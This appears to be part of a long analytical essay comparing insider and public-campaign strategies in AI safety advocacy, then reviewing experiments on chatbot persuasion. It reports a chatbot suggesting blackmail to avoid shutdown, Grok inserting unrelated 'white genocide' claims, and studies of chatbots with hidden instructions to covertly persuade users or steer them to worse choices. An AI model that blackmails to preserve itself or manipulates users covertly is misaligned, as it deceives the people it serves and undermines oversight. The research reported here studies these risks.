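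## The dispute over whether AI safety should address insiders or the public

For most of its history, the AI safety network followed an insider strategy, seeking change through officials, experts and companies. Since 2023, a growing part of it has turned to a public strategy, working through voters, protest and mass media. The two camps largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether a popular movement would help or embarrass the experts.

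### Vaughan's lessons from the free-market economists

Kerry Vaughan made an early case for patience in *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals*, an essay from about 2016. Vaughan wrote that Hayek and his allies had treated academic standing as their main source of power, while effective altruists were tempted to pursue money, recruits and attention. The neoliberals kept out of party politics and had alternative policies ready for when events discredited the old ones. When universities would not hire free-market economists, donors paid for professorships and supported promising students. Hayek's allies also described an appealing society to work toward, which Vaughan thought effective altruists had not yet had the courage to do.

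The essay also cautions that the free-market economists were lucky in their timing, and that their business supporters may have bent the ideas to suit themselves. The economists could also be dogmatic. John Blundell, who ran the Institute of Economic Affairs, wrote that he would favour freedom even if prosperity went with socialism. Someone who holds that view can ignore any evidence about how well markets work, and Vaughan thought such faith might have contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

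Vaughan took most of the tactics from the neoliberals' own writings, but cautioned that successful movements rewrite their history. One of those tactics also suits AI safety badly, because free-market economists had a natural constituency in business, which liked hearing that large companies did little harm. AI safety advocates ask some of the world's richest companies to slow down, so they need to find support elsewhere, unless they accept help from companies such as Anthropic and the suspicion that comes with it.

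### What the insiders achieved

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) credits insiders with Biden's executive order on AI, the British institute that tests AI models, and the testing and transparency rules in the European Union's 2024 AI Act. Inside AI companies, safety researchers secured computing power for their work and created a culture in which staff criticise competitors that are lax about safety.

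Trump has since rescinded the order, and the EU has moved to delay and weaken its Act. Critics also suspect companies of "safetywashing", or employing safety researchers as cover while they build more powerful models. A 2024 survey asked 17 prominent people in AI safety about the field's mistakes. According to Transformer, the most common complaints were that the field argued too theoretically and was too insular.

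Even Leicht, the best-known opponent of a popular movement, thinks the old approach no longer works. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* attributes the successes of 2023 to advocates who shaped politicians' first encounters with AI, above all Rishi Sunak's. By 2025, few politicians were meeting the subject for the first time, and the industry had its own advocates.

### Leicht's case against a movement

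In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht wrote that the arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to draw large crowds to protests, so organisers would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or inequality. Those people would commit themselves to simple demands, which go out of date. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a particular computing threshold, would have been making an unworkable demand by the time Leicht wrote. It would also struggle to change its demands as quietly as experts can, because its members may see a change as betrayal.

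Leicht also thinks a movement could not tell whether it was succeeding. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the count to decide when to switch from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure reductions in the risk of extinction. Without such a measure, he expects members to drift towards causes that are easier to explain, and politicians to satisfy them with rules that do little about catastrophic risk.

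Leicht also worries that organisers would undermine the support they already have. He thinks the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws in 2025 partly because senators believed that the opposition to it was genuine. If donors had spent the previous year building that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as astroturfing, which means passing off a paid campaign as a grassroots one. He argues that politicians care little about winning 5,000 activists unless those activists represent millions of other voters, and that activists recruited by a donor are poor evidence of such wide support.

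He prefers narrow groups that represent a specific constituency, such as artists worried about copyright. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. He advises the field's donors to avoid movement-building altogether.

The argument about changing demands is Leicht's strongest, and it applies to laws as well as slogans. But he compares a movement's likely faults with an insider strategy that he admits has stopped working. Alex McCoy, then an organiser at the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that Leicht's view was typical of the field's "anti-politics". McCoy argued that Congress will eventually pass a law on AI, and that the people who turn up in numbers will influence the law's contents. Leicht fears that a broad coalition would push extinction off the agenda, but a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, a marketing group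 that works on AI safety, found that the public already ranked extinction last among worries about AI.

### The case for public pressure

Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, made the fullest case for public action in *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025). It described most advocacy as led by experts, slow and cut off from public energy, and estimated that civic safety groups received less than 0.1 per cent of global AI funding. It argued that a movement could make companies and politicians proceed with the caution the public already wanted.

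Cathy Rogers told Transformer that AI campaigners could learn from the variety within the climate movement, where some groups try to change how everyone thinks and others buy shares in oil companies or fight local elections. The movement stays united because everyone in it wants to limit global warming. Rogers was unsure whether people worried about copyright, chatbots and extinction could agree on a comparable goal. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, took a different lesson from climate campaigning, that campaigners should never trust the industry. He thinks some safety advocates still divide AI companies into good and bad when all of them are in the same race.

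Climate protest is a mixed precedent, since global emissions kept rising for decades after it began. In its own analysis for Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab lists the conditions that help movements grow, but also notes that AI campaigners face a rich industry and a technology that has appealing benefits and is changing too fast for public awareness to keep up.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) cites research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable policy outcome since 1945. The research shows that public campaigns can work, but not how often they do, because it counts only the successes.

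Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of the British campaign against the slave trade. Its organisers formed a committee in 1787 and Parliament banned the trade in 1807, though slavery continued in most of the empire for about three more decades. Miller told Transformer that the abolitionists changed the public's mind very quickly, and the historical record supports this. By 1792 Parliament had received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, and the Commons had voted to end the trade gradually.

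The law took much longer. The House of Lords stalled, war with revolutionary France made reform look dangerous, and the campaign almost stopped. It recovered in 1806 with a new government and a shrewd insider tactic. James Stephen, a lawyer, had proposed banning British ships from supplying slaves to enemy colonies, which ministers could present as a war measure. Parliament agreed, ending much of the trade a year before the full ban passed. So the campaign is as good an example of insider work as of public protest.

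The campaign against the slave trade also differs from AI safety. The trade was already harming people, and survivors such as Olaudah Equiano could describe it, whereas AI campaigners mostly warn about harms that have not happened. Britain could ban its own trade without other countries' agreement, but a halt to advanced AI would need at least the United States and China. Officials could also check whether slave ships were still leaving Liverpool. Miller replies that slavery too was "deeply embedded in the economy" and extremely costly to abolish. That is true, though Parliament eased the problem in 1833 by paying slave owners £20 million.

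### Paid creators, marches and hunger strikes

ControlAI, a British campaign group, reached far more people by paying established creators than through its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration in 2025 got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* got 1.8 million. These figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, which also reports that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 per cent of their output in that time dealt with AI's effects on society.

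Views measure how many people started a video, not what they thought afterwards. Hank Green, the *SciShow* host whom ControlAI paid, said he leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone was silly. Chasing views can also distort the message. The YouTuber Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views.

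Getting people to protest has been harder. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people marched past AI companies' offices in San Francisco in March 2026. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that little more than 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington. By comparison, as many as a million people marched for the nuclear Freeze in 1982. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said in 2024 that people who really understand AI safety tend not to like protesting.

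The September 2026 warnings did not immediately change this. On 20 October a new group called Irreplaceable held a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses to demand a freeze on AI, but only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's headquarters, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). The small turnout fits the view of Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that most people in America, Europe and Australia want slower AI development but do not yet consider it very important (*Feel powerless about AI risk?*, 2026).

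A handful of activists went on hunger strike in 2025, in the Bay Area, Britain and India. Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because a one-day protest had seemed too easy to ignore. The strikers targeted companies rather than governments and got press coverage, but no company stopped work.

Irreplaceable's walkout gives some support to Leicht's fear of capture. Its partners included the Women's March, a nurses' union and Food & Water Watch, and one sign at OpenAI's offices read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". But the group still raised the risk of extinction on its sign-up page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, which quoted Evan Hubinger's view that AI could kill all humans.

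### Humans First and the charge of fake grassroots

Humans First is the closest thing to a test of Leicht's warning about astroturfing. Joe Allen, a colleague of Steve Bannon, began discussing the group in 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety. In January 2026 Zhang and another Center staff member incorporated it in California, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The Center also gave the group an initial loan to repay from donations.

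It began as a nonpartisan group with left and right wings. At a meeting in a New York church hall in March, Allen shared the event with Jeremy Ornstein, a left-wing climate activist. A month later the group announced that it was now for conservatives only, under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Kremer said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the original plan was a great idea that was never going to work, because left and right use different words and organise in different ways.

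The group then held town halls, including nine in one month, according to Spitfire News. On 18 May more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that most people in the White House held the opposite view, and that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring approval.

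Conservative opponents quickly attacked the group's origins. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called the group a "censorship vehicle" that left-wing effective altruists had disguised for a conservative audience. The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, wrote that one can change the wrapper on a product but not the ideology of a real movement. Kremer answered that Dustin Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First was independent by the time she took over, and that she had never taken his money. She accused her critics of taking money from the industry.

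The critics were right about who set the group up, but that does not make its supporters' opinions fake. Bannon had been warning about AI and jobs for more than a year before the letter. The group's current demands also show Kremer's independence. Its October platform proposed export controls and visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). People in AI safety have long supported export controls on chips, but visa restrictions look more like an ordinary "America First" demand. If the Center for AI Safety hoped to control the group's message, it seems to have lost that control within months. This counts against the charge of a puppet campaign and supports Leicht's prediction of drift.

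It is unclear whether the accusation did any harm. Trump did not adopt the letter's proposal, but his advisers had opposed approval before anyone wrote about the group's funding.

### Radical flanks and polarisation

Most movements have a radical flank, a minority that uses tactics others find unacceptable. Rogers told Transformer that these radicals can help by drawing attention to an issue, or can taint everyone in the movement, particularly if they turn violent. Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 and was widely disliked. The group said it had failed, but researchers at Social Change Lab credit it with making home insulation a far more prominent issue, and more moderate organisations then used that attention to win changes in policy.

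Other research supports both parts of Rogers's answer. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people liked a moderate group better when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of American protests in the 1960s found that nonviolent protests helped the Democrats, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans. Leicht accepts that a radical flank can help, but only when the public can tell the moderates apart from it. He doubts the public could do so in AI safety, where few people know the organisations and many of the organisations share donors.

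The risk became concrete on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The 20-year-old whom police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The Center for AI Safety had already shown how little association it would tolerate. It parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. (Sherman said he regretted the words.)

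Five months after the attack, members of Congress were more receptive than ever to warnings about extinction. So the violence did no obvious lasting damage, though one incident cannot show what a series would do.

Polarisation may be the larger danger. De Simone wants AI safety to avoid what happened to climate change, which became a party issue in the United States as the movement grew. Merve Hickok thinks that money on both sides of the AI debate has already polarised safety, since policymakers now see it as something to either embrace or push back against. The insider strategy gave no protection from this, since Biden's order became a Democratic policy just because he issued it.

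One possible answer is for each political side to persuade its own voters. By October 2026, Ornstein was leading Irreplaceable's rally outside OpenAI while Kremer courted Trump's supporters. Republicans may believe Kremer when they would ignore a climate activist. But parties can compete by rejecting whatever the other side wants, and most members of Congress who demanded action after the September warnings were Democrats. Nobody has yet tested which effect is stronger for AI.

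### If there is little time

The Mont Pelerin Society waited 26 years for its first clear policy success, and the Federalist Society waited 13. If AI that could escape human control is only a few years away, even a well-run campaign on that schedule will finish too late.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the forecast. Suppose a patient strategy has a 50 per cent chance of working but needs 20 years, while a hasty one has a 10 per cent chance and needs three. Each is useful only if dangerous AI has not arrived first, so:

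chance of success in time = chance the strategy works × chance that dangerous AI has not yet arrived

| Forecast for dangerous AI | Patient strategy | Hasty strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent likely within 3 years, 95 per cent within 20 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5 per cent | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent |
| 5 per cent likely within 3 years, 50 per cent within 20 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent | 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5 per cent |

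The numbers are invented, but they show that two people who agree about tactics can sensibly choose different strategies if they disagree about dates, and why a campaigner unsure of the date might want a mix of strategies.

One reply to the timing problem is Friedman's advice to have proposals ready, because a crisis can bring about in weeks changes that decades of persuasion could not. Wiblin expects further AI incidents to cause sudden jumps in public concern, and thinks politicians especially fear blame for a disaster they had been warned about. In a partial test of this approach in September 2026, several bills were ready, but Congress went home without passing any. Proposals about AI also become outdated faster than Friedman's did, as Leicht's example of the GPT-4 pause shows. And countries could survive stagflation and learn from it, whereas the first unmistakable proof of the danger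 from AI might come too late to act on.

Another reply is that much of the slow work is already done. Over the past decade, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on getting elite institutions to take the risk seriously, so people who share their concerns now work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. They can act at once if an opportunity arises. But officials lose their posts when governments change, and employees can grow attached to the companies they are meant to restrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy" with the companies. Still, the September warnings reached so many people largely because they came from current and former insiders, so a public strategy also benefits from having insiders.

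Advocates of public campaigning reply that opinion can move much faster than institutions. The abolitionists needed only five years to fill Parliament with petitions. Wiblin describes a cascade, similar to Kuran's model, in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next, and asks readers to start by telling friends and family what they think. Vael Gates, who founded the grassroots group Humans in Control, expresses more urgency in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026), writing that the window for slowing AI is probably short and that groups need money within weeks. But Gates also says that grassroots work takes time, as does turning money into results, so the public strategy has a timing problem too.

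Election campaigning combines the insider and public strategies because it needs rich donors as well as sympathetic voters. Less than three weeks before the midterms, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the AI industry's main super PAC had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of money.

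Finally, campaigners could try to delay the technology itself, which would give every slower strategy more time. Wiblin thinks the American government could do this fairly easily if it wanted to. Only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which are made in a handful of factories and housed in enormous buildings at known addresses. But delay would have to be one of the country's top two or three priorities, and Wiblin agrees that it isn't.

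## How well AI changes minds in experiments

The campaigns described so far relied on human persuaders, which is one reason they took decades. A chatbot can argue with millions of people at once, and researchers have begun to measure how well it persuades them. In a typical experiment, participants rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rate it again. A control group chats about something else. If the people who discussed the policy end at an average of 62 and the control group at 50, the effect is 12 points. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert effects into standard deviations, which express a change relative to how much people's answers vary.

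In experiments, chatbots usually change people's views more than political advertisements do. In one experiment published in *Nature*, about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, puts this at roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

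Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with advertising. Chatbots raised the share of participants who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots replied to each participant and typically wrote about 600 words. The comparison doesn't show that AI would be more persuasive than a person in the same conversation.

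### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI the same persuasion task. In four experiments, 6,923 paid online participants held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. Three experiments covered ten British policy questions, and the fourth covered charitable giving.

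The human persuaders were skilled and had reason to try hard. One group came from the top tenth of 1,154 ordinary people who had entered a four-round persuasion contest. Another was made up of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy questions, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

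| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the contest | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's average effect was larger than the estimated effect of any individual person. Among participants who had opposed a policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

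During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about 1 point, which could be due to chance. Counting only the second experiment, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after it.

The UK AI Security Institute paid for the research and employs several of the team. An institute that studies the dangers of AI may prefer alarming results, but the researchers registered their main analyses in advance and released their data. A more serious limit is that the setting suited AI. Everyone had to type, nobody could paste in prepared text, and the persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A canvasser on a doorstep or an adviser whom a minister has known for years might do better.

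### Speed, length and the number of claims

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the chatbots write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters then fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

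So AI was more persuasive because it said more, not because it chose better words or understood people better. An unrestricted chatbot made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent.

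Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up. They were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones. An organisation could therefore use the same method to spread a false idea. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that chatbots can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, though correcting people afterwards reverses the increase.

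It is less certain that AI's lead comes from making more claims than that the lead exists. The researchers randomly assigned the limits on speed and length, but not the number of claims, and shortening a reply removes other things besides facts. Still, when the researchers analysed the number of claims and the number of words together, claims were the better predictor of persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, also supports the explanation. Halving the length of the AI's replies did not detectably weaken their effect, but removing the facts did.

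However, telling a chatbot to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. When Chen and colleagues told the four models in their first experiment to persuade with information, the effect rose slightly for three of them but fell from 17 points to 13 for GPT-4.1.

### What remained after ten months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the policy experiments to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 did. For most of them, about ten months had passed since the conversation.

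| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| People | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

Months later, the AI's effect had shrunk by about six-sevenths. The remaining 1.9 points are still surprising for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and they are hard to explain as politeness, since participants had little reason by then to please a researcher. But the margin of error runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and the team had not registered the follow-up in advance. With only two measurements, it is also unclear whether the effect was still fading or had settled.

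*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot that argued about moral questions had a larger effect after two weeks than immediately after the conversation. But the study had only about 50 participants, and its two-week result was barely statistically significant, so the much larger follow-up is a better guide.

People might keep a new view if a chatbot argued for it repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, but another team did, using a different method.

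### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed at once. A company might instead try stealth persuasion, in which a chatbot argues for a position without revealing that it is doing so.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and paid registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered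 a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. Yet after five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news and put suggested questions about money on the home page. By the end, 60 per cent of the stealth group had seen at least one mention.

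Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, only just distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, stealth persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The open conversation therefore had a persuasion rate of at least 21 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for Henry Manne's course for judges. But participants answered minutes after the conversation, whereas the figure for judges is based on votes they cast over many years.

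People in the stealth group rated their chatbot as more biased and more eager to persuade than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. These differences were small, at 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. Use did not fall detectably during the study, but the researchers were paying people to use the chatbot at least ten times a week. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

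Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded both this study and the one by Chen and colleagues. A donor worried about AI would presumably have more use for evidence that chatbots are dangerous manipulators, so the funding is little reason to doubt a result that suggests otherwise.

### How the two results fit together

The stealth study does not contradict the contest with the debaters, since it also found that an open conversation has a large effect. Hackenburg and colleagues measured what happens once somebody is discussing a policy with a persuasive chatbot. The stealth study also took into account how seldom that happens in ordinary use, and how little a passing remark achieves. A simple formula separates these causes:

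average effect = share of people reached × effect on each person reached

Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who heard an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on each person reached. If the brief mentions had worked as well as the open conversation, which had an effect of 0.36, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18. So failing to reach everyone roughly halved the effect, and the weaker message cut it to about a fifth of that.

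The weakness of the message fits the finding about claims. In a stealth conversation, the sentences mentioning basic income typically totaled 54 words, while the open chatbot wrote 212 words about it. The effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was about 0.14, twice the overall figure. But Velez and colleagues looked for this pattern only afterwards, and these people may have differed from the rest.

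More frequent mentions did not seem to persuade users more. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for arguments heard more than twice as many as the third with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further.

Familiarity did not make up for a weak message either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a record of helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive, but not human ones. Participants in the stealth study had used their chatbot for a month and had come to trust it a little more. The effect was somewhat larger among those who trusted it, but the difference could be due to chance.

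Hidden persuasion can work well when users ask a chatbot about the decision it is meant to influence. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in which 233 people asked an AI adviser about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Some advisers had a secret aim of promoting a worse option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and at least three-quarters of participants still called them helpful.

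People probably have weaker views about an imaginary purchase than about government policy, which would make them easier to persuade. But the experiment suggests voters in the stealth study were not especially good at resisting hidden persuasion. They mostly talked about other things. According to Anthropic data that Velez and colleagues cite, elections and voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026. Users asked for a voting recommendation in about one conversation in 10,000.

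Scarce attention also helps to explain why strong experimental results have had so little visible effect on politics. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli 2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use superhuman persuaders, we should see them working by now, and we do not. This is a fair challenge to the most alarming forecasts, but weaker evidence that nothing is happening, because a shift of 1 or 2 points would be hard to notice among the other things that affect an election. Cost does not seem to be the obstacle. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih 2026) reports an estimate of $48 to $75 per voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods, though traditional methods still reach large numbers of voters more easily.

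### Opinions and actions

A campaign usually needs some people to act as well as agree. In the last of the four contests between AI and people, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on donations.

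AI advice does not always change how much people donate. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a donation with an AI adviser, discuss it with another person, or decide without advice. Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but their donations were no different. One likely reason this result differs from Hackenburg and colleagues' is that they had told their chatbot to raise money, whereas an adviser can be convincing without a particular aim and may give reasons on both sides.

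Several of the same researchers had already studied more closely whether chatbots can get people to act. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, chatbots tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The chatbots raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another.

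The team tested many versions of the chatbot, with different models and strategies, and compared each version's effect on support for the petition with its effect on signing. The two effects were unrelated. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signatures by 16 points, compared with 24 points for a strategy that combined several techniques, such as appealing to emotion and asking people to plan how they would act.

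With only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship. Even with so few versions, though, they found that the ones participants felt they had learned most from also changed opinions most. They found no such pattern for signatures, so persuading people probably does differ from moving them to act.

The two effects also occurred mostly in different people. Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already supported it. A chatbot might therefore help AI safety campaigners to mobilise their many passive sympathisers, although signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march.

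### Labels, warnings and accusations of bias

Laws in several places require or would require companies to label AI-written text. These labels seem to do little to limit persuasion, though they may be useful for other reasons. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a policy message that was labeled as written by an expert AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the labels.

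Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them works better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were warned before a conversation that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Their opinions changed about 48 per cent less than those of participants who were not warned. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable further effect. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

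Accusations of political bias have a similar effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some participants that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and showed them a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The chatbot was 28 per cent less persuasive with these participants, who wrote more and argued back rather than simply paying less attention.

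In that experiment, however, ChatGPT argued for economists' consensus view against common misconceptions, such as the idea that a government's budget works like a household's. The accusation reduced the share of participants who completely gave up the misconception from 34 to 22 per cent, so it made good arguments less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand's warning may do the same, since it encourages suspicion without helping people recognise what is false.

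Nobody knows how long the protection from warnings lasts either. Participants read each warning just before one conversation, and a person who sees the same notice every day may stop reading it. AI can also persuade people who distrust it. *Just the Facts* combined three experiments on conspiracy beliefs and compared people with different levels of trust in AI. The chatbot reduced belief by about 11 points among people whose trust was well below average, and by about 17 among those whose trust was well above it.

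### Officials, judges and experts

Almost all this evidence comes from ordinary people paid to take part in studies. Hardly anyone has tested whether a chatbot can change the minds of the officials, judges and scholars whom idea campaigns target.

The closest thing to a test was in Pakistan, where Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly gave some of 1,559 trial judges access to JudgeGPT, an AI assistant. Judges who also received training designed for the tool were more likely to adopt it. But the researchers wanted to know whether AI would help judges do their jobs. Ash and Mehmood's registered plan listed job satisfaction, the number of cases judges finished and the quality of their rulings as outcomes, but not their opinions about law or policy. The rulings might still show whether judges who used the assistant began to reason differently, as rulings did for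 Manne's students.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on older AI tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, concludes that they have had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. But these tools give a judge a prediction about one defendant, whereas a chatbot can answer objections and offer reasons that apply to many cases.

Experts may be harder to persuade than the public because they know more and can spot false claims. The debating study shows a small sign of this, as AI's lead over people was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about a policy and 5.4 among those who knew more. But these were all ordinary survey participants, and a treasury official knows far more about tax policy than they do. On subjects they know little about, officials may be no harder to persuade than anyone else. They may also be more likely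 than most people to ask a chatbot about policy, which would remove the main obstacle to stealth persuasion.

Officials also have more to lose by changing their minds than participants in an anonymous survey do, since a minister who changes position may have to answer to colleagues, voters and a party. If Kuran is right about preference falsification, a chatbot could change what many officials privately think without changing what they say, and an experiment that measures only private opinion could not predict what they would do.

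Finally, the experiments are much shorter than the campaigns. The stealth study exposed people to persuasion for eight weeks, and the follow-up to the debating study reached about ten months. Researchers could follow Manne's judges for decades because courts keep their rulings, but nobody has followed people who have discussed politics with a chatbot for years.

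## How AI could speed up or distort a campaign aimed at elites

Officials, judges and editors form their views partly by reading papers, briefs and letters from the public, following the news and questioning their staff. AI could influence them through any of these channels, even if few of them discuss policy with a chatbot. Some of this influence is well documented, but much is still conjecture.

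### Papers, briefs and model laws

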